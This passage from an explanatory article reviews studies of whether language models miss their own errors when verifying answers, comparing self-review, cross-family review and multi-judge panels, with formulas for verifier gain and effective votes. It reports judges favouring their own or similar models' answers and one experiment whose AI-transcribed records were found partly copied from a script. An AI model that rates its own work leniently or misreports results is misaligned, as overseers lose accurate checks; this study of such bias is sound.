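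They do show that recognition can influence judgment. They trained three models to pick out their own text and then had them rank answers to general instructions. In the condition with the largest effect, gpt-oss-20b moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model moved its own up by 0.45. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly moved its own answers down. When the researchers instead trained gpt-oss-20b to claim Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. They didn't measure whether the rankings became less accurate, and most verifiers haven't been trained this way.

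Writing style can also affect a verdict even when the model doesn't recognize the text as its own. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced self-preference to familiarity. A judge gives higher scores to text that is more predictable to it, as its own text usually is. Hiding the author's name or opening a new conversation wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from the wording.

### When the source is hidden and the context is fresh

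If a model goes easy on its errors only because an earlier turn makes them look like its own, the effect should disappear in a fresh context, as it did with the code patches. If the cause is style, the effect should remain, but it should also apply to correct answers and be weaker for short answers that carry little style. If the cause is a gap that affects both generating and checking answers, the effect should remain mainly on wrong answers, and the model should often repeat its error even if it never sees its first answer.

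Jin and colleagues had medical-image models judge short answers in fresh contexts, without saying who wrote them. The models favoured their own wrong answers by 17.6 points, and seeing themselves give those answers earlier in a conversation can't explain any of that. They also favoured their own correct answers by 10.5 points, so that much of the bias could come from the style of the answers or from solving the question again and reaching the same answer. The remaining 7 points came largely from one model and best fit a gap in knowledge that affects both its answers and its judgements.

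Familiarity may also account for part of those 7 points. Correct short answers from different models look much alike, while wrong ones differ, so a model's own wrong answer may be more familiar to it than another model's. With answers this short, though, familiarity is hard to separate from the gap itself, because whatever led the model to give the wrong answer also makes that answer predictable to it.

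The best evidence for a shared gap is that these models mostly repeated their errors when they answered again without seeing their first answer, so they could not have been defending it.

Style can influence the verifier more when it reads a whole solution, as in the studies of olympiad proofs and long reasoning. When a model reviews an answer in the conversation that produced it, the earlier turn also influences it, along with style and any shared gap, so we can't tell which of the three made it miss its mistakes.

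## Do stronger models and more similar models share more blind spots?

If a verifier misses an error because it has the same gap as the generator, closely related models should miss more of each other's errors than unrelated ones. The effect of model strength is harder to predict, because stronger models have fewer gaps, but the errors they still make may be the hardest for any check to find. Lu and colleagues studied both questions with 37 open-weight models and concluded that strong models are poor at checking themselves and good at checking others. Part of that pattern could arise even if no model had special trouble with its own errors.

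### Thirty-seven models and nine tasks

The models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek lines. Sixteen are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other 21 have also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and, in some cases, to reason at length. Most of the analyses use only these 21. The nine tasks were 3SAT logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of maths problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, natural science and social science. The prompt asked the verifier to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, without suggesting that the verifier might have written the answer itself.

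Lu and colleagues compared the settings by verifier gain, the precision of the accepted answers minus the generator's unaided accuracy. The gain describes what would happen with unlimited attempts, so they also ran rejection sampling on 144 pairs of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher gain improved more, and the improvement matched the gain more closely with ten attempts than with three. The gain can still overstate the improvement, because its formula pools the answers to all the questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the other 40% wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones has a precision of 82%, a gain of 22 points, but accuracy stays at 60% because new attempts never turn a wrong answer into a right one. Tan and colleagues found that models make many such repeated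 errors.

Verifiers that were better at solving the problems also gave more accurate verdicts overall. But compared with weaker verifiers, they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier and solver came from different families. More accurate models gained no more from self-verification than less accurate ones. The differences were clearest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, which gained very little from checking their own answers.

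The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its R1 model. When a Qwen model checks one of them, the study counts this as cross-family verification. If related models share blind spots, this classification would make the difference between related and unrelated verifiers look smaller than it is.

### Less room to improve

Verifier gain can never exceed one minus the generator's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, however good the verifier. If *a* is the generator's accuracy and *r* is the verifier's false acceptance rate divided by its acceptance rate for correct answers, the formula for the gain becomes

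gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*)

A verifier that accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from every generator would have an *r* of one third. Its gain would be 15 points for a generator that is right 10% of the time, 27 at 37%, 22 at 60% and 6 at 90%.

In self-verification, a stronger verifier is also a stronger generator, so its answers leave less room for improvement. In cross-family verification, strong and weak verifiers check roughly the same mixture of answers, so a better verifier brings a bigger gain. We would therefore expect the gain to rise with verifier strength in cross-family verification but not in self-verification, even if models treated their own errors the same way as other models' errors.

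Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to correct for this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement. They had base models from older families, such as Llama 2 and Qwen-1.5, each sample 128 answers per maths question and score them. With some scoring methods, the relative gain from self-verification rose steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the absolute gain showed no such trend. Lu and colleagues found little or no gain from self-verification in their strongest models, and attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's older models. The choice of measure may also explain some of the disagreement.

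The relative gain has the opposite bias. The unchanging verifier above closes 55% of the distance to perfect accuracy for a generator that is right 60% of the time, and 64% for one right 90% of the time. A relative gain that rises with strength therefore doesn't prove that stronger models check themselves better. Comparing how often verifiers accept right and wrong answers is safer.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

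Song and colleagues also paired different models from the Llama 2 and Qwen-2 lines, changing only the generator or only the verifier at a time. Gains were bigger with larger verifiers and smaller with larger generators. Song and colleagues attributed the smaller gains to larger generators making errors that were harder to detect. But larger generators also had less room to improve, so the gains alone don't prove this explanation.

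*Variation in Verification* gives more direct evidence because it counts how many wrong answers each verifier rejected. Fourteen open-weight models and GPT-4o judged each other's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. For a fair comparison, the study measured how often verifiers accepted wrong answers only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models are from Alibaba, so a shared blind spot may have contributed to this gap. But nearly all the verifiers, including those from other companies, accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. Acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly as generators got stronger.

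A better verifier didn't help strong generators much either. With GPT-4o as the verifier, weak to medium generators gained the most. On one group of fairly easy maths problems, checking cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The strongest generators never gained more than about 10 points, and GPT-4o helped them little more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

An invented example shows how much of the pattern that Lu and colleagues found could come from these two causes. Every line has a weak model, which gets 50% of questions right, and a strong model, which gets 80% right. All verifiers accept 90% of correct answers. A weak verifier accepts 50% of a weak model's errors and 80% of a strong model's. A strong verifier accepts 30% of a weak model's errors and 60% of a strong model's. These rates depend only on how strong the two models are, so the example has no own-error effect.

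| Verifier | Own wrong answers accepted | Other lines' wrong answers accepted | Gain on own answers | Gain on other lines' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 65% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Strong | 60% | 45% | 6 points | 15 points |

Compared with the weak verifier, the strong one accepts more of its own errors and fewer of other lines' errors, and its gain is smaller on its own answers and larger on other lines' answers. These are the trends Lu and colleagues report, so the trends can't show that models become more biased towards their own errors as they get stronger.

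The results within each model line are harder to explain away. The false acceptance rate often rose with the verifier's size, most clearly in the DeepSeek line, even though the largest model in a line checks only smaller ones, whose errors should be easier to catch. Models in the same line may share blind spots, but the rate would also rise if verifiers became more lenient with size.

Averages over all verifiers are also more informative than trends, because much of the bias cancels. In the example, the average is 55% in both settings, so a clear difference between the settings would need another explanation. An own-error effect is plausible. But unlike Jin and colleagues, Lu and colleagues didn't adjust for leniency and deceptiveness, so we can't tell how large the effect is in their models. Their practical advice is better supported, because a strong reasoning model gained little from checking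 its own answers again in these experiments, whatever the reason.

### Models that already check themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained so little: these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't show that a model checked its work well. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also among the most accurate models, so it's hard to tell whether they gained little because they had already checked their work or because they had little room to improve.

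Unlike a lack of room, earlier self-checking could create a real own-error effect, because the model has already missed the errors that remain. A verifier that reviews answers differently might catch them.

The comparison between base and post-trained models has the same difficulty, because post-training changes the generator along with the verifier. Post-training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%. It also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification, while their gain from verifying other model lines rose, especially for Qwen3. But the post-trained model checks a better set of answers than the base model did, with fewer and probably subtler errors. Having the base and post-trained versions judge the same answers would separate the two changes.

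Larger models can also be better at judging their own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ranked its right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.77, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached about 0.89. Other model lines didn't all show the same improvement. The test covered only models checking their own answers, so a model could improve on it and still be worse at catching its own errors than other models' errors.

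### Where strength helps and where it doesn't

The benefit of checking also depended on the task. In the study by Lu and colleagues, gains were larger for maths problems, Sudoku and 3SAT than for questions that require factual knowledge. Gains were also smaller for matrix multiplication, which has no shortcut for checking. We would expect this pattern if checking helps most when it doesn't require answering the question again.

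Song and colleagues found an even clearer case of this on trivia. Qwen-2 models' accuracy rose from 14% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion, but self-verification added less than one point at every size.

The same study also included four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved only 8.8% of them, but self-verification raised this by 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. So even when answers are easy to check, self-verification helps only if the verifier is strong enough to check them.

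### Does it matter whether models write alike?

If strong verifiers miss errors because the reasoning is familiar, they should accept more errors from models that write solutions similar to their own. Lu and colleagues tested this with the three smallest post-trained models in each line, all with at most 14 billion parameters. They used a separate program to turn each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how close two models' embeddings were on average.

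Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both in the 24 pairs within a line and in the 108 pairs across lines. Across lines, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose. Within lines, gains were too small to show much of a relationship. A second measure, how predictable the generator's text was to the verifier, gave similar results for false acceptance. But within lines the gain rose very slightly with predictability, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

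Two models may write similar solutions because both are good at maths. Strong models' errors are harder to catch, and strong models have less room to improve, so the correlation could appear even if verifiers didn't respond to similarity. The 132 pairs also come from only 12 models, so they provide far less evidence than 132 unrelated pairs would.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with both problems in a study of 38 models. They measured similarity on answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then counted how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. They held accuracy fixed, and their uncertainty estimates accounted for each model appearing in many pairs. After these adjustments, similarity in meaning, which they also measured with embeddings, had no clear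 relationship with shared errors (the rank correlation between distance in meaning and shared errors was −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.07).

A different measure did slightly better. Tieman and Markou compressed text from two models, separately and together, as a zip program would. If the combined text compresses especially well, the models write with similar patterns. After a correction for character frequency, pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation between distance and shared wrong answers was −0.15, or −0.22 when similarity in meaning was also held fixed.

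The relationship is weak, and shared wrong answers are not the same as false acceptances. Lu and colleagues also measured similarity on the problems that the verifiers judged, which may reveal more than open-ended prompts do. Still, the newer result casts doubt on whether choosing a verifier whose text looks different is enough to avoid shared errors.

### Similar mistakes and lenient judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by the answers that models choose. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement that we would expect from accuracy alone:

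CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. On four-option questions, two models with 80% accuracy would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess, 9.7/34.7, or 0.28. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means perfect agreement. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different answers. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option when these are available.

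They then tested whether judges favour similar models. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. Nine models with 7 to 72 billion parameters then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference. All nine tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple choice (51% against 41%).

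Part of the correlation between judges' scores and model similarity is harmless, since a good judge should give accurate models higher scores, and accurate models tend to resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained significant for all nine judges. The remaining correlation could come from shared errors rather than a preference for style, since a judge that solves the questions itself also accepts the errors it shares with similar models. The scores count both correct answers and wrong answers that the judge accepted, so we can't tell from them how much of the extra credit went to errors.

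Goel and colleagues also asked whether mistakes become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty wasn't a major cause of the trend.

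Some of this may come from how CAPA defines chance agreement. Models make some of the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more tempting, and CAPA counts both effects as similarity. Faulty answer keys, which Bradley found in MMLU-Pro, could also strengthen the trend. When two good models both give the right answer and the key marks it wrong, their measured accuracy falls but their agreement doesn't. As models improve, a larger share of their supposed errors comes from the key.

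*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) raises a further problem for models that approve or reject items. The same agreement score can correspond to very different correlations between the models' errors, depending on how often the models approve. The paper recommends using such scores for a first screening and measuring errors separately on good and bad items.

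Goel and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Their study covers only multiple-choice questions, and it can't show that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it weaker.

### Shared errors among 2026 models

Tieman and Markou's baseline, unlike CAPA's, accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. For each question, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers match. Pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted. The average excess, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar.

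More recent judges provide further evidence that strong models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The frontier judges were more accurate than the open-weight ones, but their errors were more strongly correlated. Judges from different frontier providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The average between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

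This suggests that similar strength can matter as much as a shared developer. But the experiment doesn't identify the cause, and the models chose the better of two answers rather than deciding whether one answer was correct. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) also found that frontier models all fail together far more often than their pairwise correlations predict, even with only one model from each provider.

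Models from the same family don't always make more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, or rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data, by contrast, models from the same company agreed more. Perhaps family makes little difference on questions that mislead nearly every model.

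Even if strong models share errors with each other, a weaker verifier that errs on different questions isn't necessarily a better choice, because it makes more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the more independent groups of judges didn't always have the most accurate majority vote.

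## When does a second model catch more than a second pass by the same model?

If a second model lacks some of the first one's weaknesses, it should find errors that another pass by the first model would miss. In experiments, an outside model often did find more, but mainly when it was also the better reviewer. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from having different weaknesses.

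### Equal numbers of checks and equally good reviewers

Two imperfect reviewers almost always find more errors together than either finds alone, even if both are the same model. Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of finding each error, and its second attempt doesn't depend on its first. One review then finds 40% of the errors on average, and two find 64%. So a pair of reviews by models A and B would find more than one review by A even if B were a copy of A. In a small fact-checking study of 12 news articles, Song found that Claude caught 56% of the errors, GPT-5.4 caught 77%, and the two together caught 86%. But the combined figure pools six reviews and each model's own figure pools only three, so the comparison isn't matched, as Song notes.

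Repeated readings also add false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All of them had passed the tests that Haiku could see, but 110 failed hidden tests. One reading flagged 10.7% of these faulty programs. When a flag from any of eight readings counted, the share rose to 30.0%, but 16.0% of a sample of correct programs were flagged too.

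The reviewers' ability matters as much as the number of reviews. Suppose all errors are equally hard to find, and A misses each one 60% of the time and B 40%. Two reviews by A miss 36% of the errors, a mixed pair misses 24%, and two reviews by B miss 16%. The mixed pair beats two reviews by A only because B is the better reviewer. By the same algebra as for two attempts at one question, a mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two same-model pairs. The mixed pair has to beat both same-model pairs to show that the difference between the models helps.

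*PACE* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers sent each turn of a debate at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. In four types of debate, the mixture did better than the average of the two single-model versions, but in one of the four it did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. The study's baseline was a single answer, so it didn't control for the extra computation used in debate.

*EULER* (2026), on a system for mathematical discovery, reports a test in which every setup had the same limits on tokens and computing cost. A single model averaged 9.6 verified resolutions, several copies of one model in different roles averaged 11.1, and three different models averaged 12.8. But the mixed team led by only 1.7 resolutions, and some of that lead may come from giving each job to the model that does it best.

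### Song's thirty texts

Song compared all three kinds of pair. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted 150 errors in them. Song ran ten kinds of review, with 90 sessions each. Claude reviewed the texts in four ways: in the original conversation, a second time in that conversation, as a sub-agent that also saw the original request, and in a fresh session with only the text. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the texts with and without the request. A program then matched the reviewers' complaints to the planted errors.

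One fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4, both without the request, matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%), which put the mixed pair 14 points ahead (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). However, a single review by GPT-5.4 also matched 64 errors. For 29 of the texts, Song could also compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76, a difference of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Much of the mixed pair's advantage could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

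Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, 35 of which both models found. If their chances of finding an error had been unrelated, we would expect about 24 in common and a combined total of about 96, so some errors were probably hard for both. But two reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models. Across all the sessions, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, and two GPT-5.4 reviews shared 59%. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%, and a Claude review and a Flash review shared 37%.

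Two models' findings can overlap little because one model finds fewer errors, even if they have the same blind spots. Flash found only 20% of the errors per session and Claude 27%, so their overlap couldn't exceed about 74% even if Claude had found everything that Flash found. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to Claude and GPT-5.4 caught only two more errors, which raised the share found to 58.0%.

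#### Code, documents and a cheap reviewer

Claude did better on code, with an F1 score of 40.7. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2 with the request and 29.8 without it. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 and Claude 24.5, and every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude did with any kind of review. Song suggests that Claude may understand the programming patterns in its own code better than an outside model does.

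The scoring is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors in code than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%), but it had a lower F1 score because a smaller share of its complaints matched a planted error (35.6% against 46.9%). The program counted a complaint as a false alarm even if it described a real mistake that was already in the code before the errors were planted. Claude had made those mistakes itself, so the scoring penalised reviewers for finding the errors that Claude would be most likely to miss. Song didn't check by hand how often this happened.

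Flash, the cheapest outside reviewer, scored 24.0 with the request and 27.0 without it. Claude scored 27.1 in the original conversation and 28.6 in a fresh session. So a weaker outside model did no better than the model that wrote the text. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 32.3, but it wasn't significantly ahead of Claude in a fresh session.

#### How far to trust these figures

The study is a single-author preprint, and several problems affect its main comparison. The session that ran the experiment transcribed Claude's reviews into files, so the records aren't raw output. Song dropped one run after finding 92% of its error descriptions word for word in the script that wrote the files, and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified.

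Nobody checked the matching program by hand either. It could count an error as found when a reviewer named the right line but complained about something else. It also compared words in the complaints with Korean descriptions of the errors, but in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English. The program may therefore have undercounted the errors Claude found, which would make the Claude pair look worse than it was.

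The results also varied a lot between runs. Claude's three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. The mixed pair matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors depending on the runs used, and the Claude pair matched 30.0% to 42.7%. The headline figures are at the top of both ranges, though the mixed pair leads by 14 to 15 points at both ends. GPT-5.4 is the only strong outside reviewer from a recent generation, so the study can't separate the effect of a model's identity from the effect of its ability.

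Even without these problems, we could learn little from this experiment about the own-error effect, because Claude planted the errors on instruction instead of making them naturally.

### Is a fresh session enough?

A new session with the same model is the simplest alternative to a second model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used the same Claude reviews to test whether it helps. Claude's F1 score was 28.6 in a fresh session and 21.7 when it reviewed the text a second time in the same conversation, a significant difference. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1, which was not significantly worse than the fresh session. The paper's first version reported that the fresh session clearly beat the single review, but that result came from one of the three runs.

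The prompt for the repeated review told Claude to focus on parts it hadn't pointed out before. This may have led it to leave out errors it had already reported, which would lower its score even if the second look was useful. Counting the errors matched by either review in a pair avoids some of this problem. A review in the original conversation and a repeated one together matched 53 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh sessions. So a developer who wants a second review from the same model should probably open a new session, but a single review in a new session isn't clearly better than a single review in the original conversation.

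### Errors that the models made themselves

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested reviewers on natural errors, and had each model review both its own code and the other model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard competition programming problems that were newer than their training data. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions and returned a final program, which could be the original or a corrected version. The reviewers couldn't run the code. Hidden tests decided whether a program was correct, which gives these results:

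| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | none | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

Review by the other model improved GPT-5.5's code but made Claude's worse. Xiang and colleagues conclude that developers should use Claude to review GPT-5.5's code, and not the other way around. Claude was the better reviewer of both models' drafts, which alone could explain this pattern.

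If models had particular trouble with their own errors, we would expect self-review to fix fewer errors than review by the other model. Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's errors and GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own, while each fixed three of Claude's ten. Self-review therefore did worse overall, but with only ten wrong drafts from Claude, the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Over all drafts, the two kinds of self-review produced 204 correct programs and the outside reviews produced 200. Self-reviewers broke 9 correct drafts, while outside reviewers broke 18. Some of this advantage could come from self-reviewers solving the problem again, not from a preference for their own style.

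Another part of Dong's study compared how well a model and a stronger one found the first model's natural errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote steps of scientific programs, and tests written by scientists identified 81 faulty steps and 150 correct ones. Haiku and GPT-5.6 Terra each read every step eight times. When the prompt made clear which step to check, Terra flagged 72.8% of the faulty steps and 36.0% of the correct ones. Haiku flagged about 26% of the faulty steps and 18.0% of the correct ones, so it could hardly tell its errors from its correct work.

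In a single reading, Terra flagged 61.7% of the faulty steps and 19.8% of the correct ones. It caught more than twice as many errors as Haiku at about the same false alarm rate, so the difference isn't just due to how often each model raised a flag. Haiku didn't check another model's errors, so it might just be a weak reviewer.

On ordinary code, which reviewer did better depended on which comments were counted. Dong replaced Terra with a stronger model from Anthropic, the company that makes Haiku. Counting only problems that a reviewer considered serious enough to block the code, the Anthropic model's catch rate on Haiku's faulty programs was 26.4 percentage points lower than Terra's with eight readings. When Dong also counted advisory comments, the Anthropic model caught 59.1% of the faulty programs and Terra 34.5%, but the Anthropic model also flagged more of the correct programs (34.0%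 against 19.3%). The two models had different thresholds for blocking code, and Dong had set them to sample their answers differently, so the results don't show whether models from the same company share blind spots.

Some errors may be impossible for any reviewer to catch. In 57 of the 110 faulty programs, no reading by any of three groups of models caught the error. Two model raters judged that the written instructions for 44 of these programs didn't determine the answer the hidden tests expected. One of the raters was the agent that had run the experiments, so this figure is only suggestive. But a second model can't reliably find a mistake that depends on something the instructions leave open.

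Song also looked at natural errors, using published results on 649 wrong answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Pairing each model's check of its own answers with a check by Claude 3 Opus caught 0.5 points more errors than two checks by the model itself, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Adding Claude raised both the share of errors caught and the false alarms for GPT-4's answers, and lowered both for Llama's. This looks more like a change in strictness than in skill. The models date from early 2024, so the result may not apply to current ones.

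### Panels and the effective number of votes

When reviewers list problems, we can combine their lists. When they only judge an answer right or wrong, people often ask several models and take a majority vote. This works best if the models are about equally accurate and tend to make different mistakes.

We can work out how many independent votes a panel is worth. Suppose that there are *k* judges, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of φ. The variance of the judges' average error is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of votes:

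n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Three judges with a correlation of φ = 0.5 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 effective votes. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, so with this correlation it could never exceed two.

The formula doesn't determine how accurate the majority will be. If three judges each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority's error rate can range from 12%, if the third judge always errs when the other two do, to 28%, if no judge ever errs alone. In the second case, the panel is worse than a single judge, despite having 1.5 effective votes.

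*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tests used short texts, each labelled by 100 people. On MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations. The fourth test was RewardBench, the set of answer pairs.

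| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size with this correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The panel was still more accurate than the average judge, which was right about 67.5% of the time. Without labelled examples to test the judges on, it's hard to know which is best, so a panel can be a reasonable choice.

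Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, 9.1% of their labels were wrong. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had erred independently. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where the judges disagreed.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs of models from the same family than for pairs from different families, though the gap was 0.109 on RewardBench. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering also raised the correlation.

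These tests may exaggerate how much models' errors overlap on questions with clear answers. People disagreed about many of the items in the first three tests, and an "error" there means disagreeing with the most common human label. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes, slightly better but far from nine. None of the judges checked its own answers, so the results measure shared errors in general, not the own-error effect.

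### Products that use a second company's model

Several companies began selling this kind of review in 2026. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which runs on a model from a different family than the one doing the work. It comments on plans, code and tests, but according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it isn't meant to change files. At first, GPT-5.4 was the reviewer for sessions that used Claude. In May, GitHub (2026) replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and added a Claude reviewer for sessions that use GPT models.

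GitHub claims that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult real-world programming tasks. It also claims that the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on tasks that involved at least three files and would normally take more than 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest ones. GitHub didn't report results for Sonnet reviewing its own work or for Opus as the reviewer, so we can't tell whether the gain came from having any reviewer, a stronger one, or one from a different company.

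Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, writes reports from many sources. With its Critique feature, a GPT model writes the report and Claude reviews and improves it. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes this as the default when Anthropic's models are enabled. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft's gauravanand (2026) reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points above the best system in the original paper for DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Compared with Researcher using a single model, Critique raised the scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58.

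These are also the company's own figures, and GPT-5.2 did the grading. Critique got a round of review that the single model didn't, so a second pass by GPT might have produced some of the gain. A reviewer can also raise a report's score by improving its structure and filling gaps, without finding any factual errors.

OpenAI released a plugin that lets its coding assistant, Codex, work inside Anthropic's Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code*, it offers an ordinary code review and an "adversarial review" that challenges design decisions. So GPT usually reviews Claude's work, which is the direction that did harm in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. But their reviewer rewrote the program without running it. A reviewer that only comments, like Rubber Duck, may do less harm because the original model can ignore a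 bad suggestion.

### The cost of an outside reviewer

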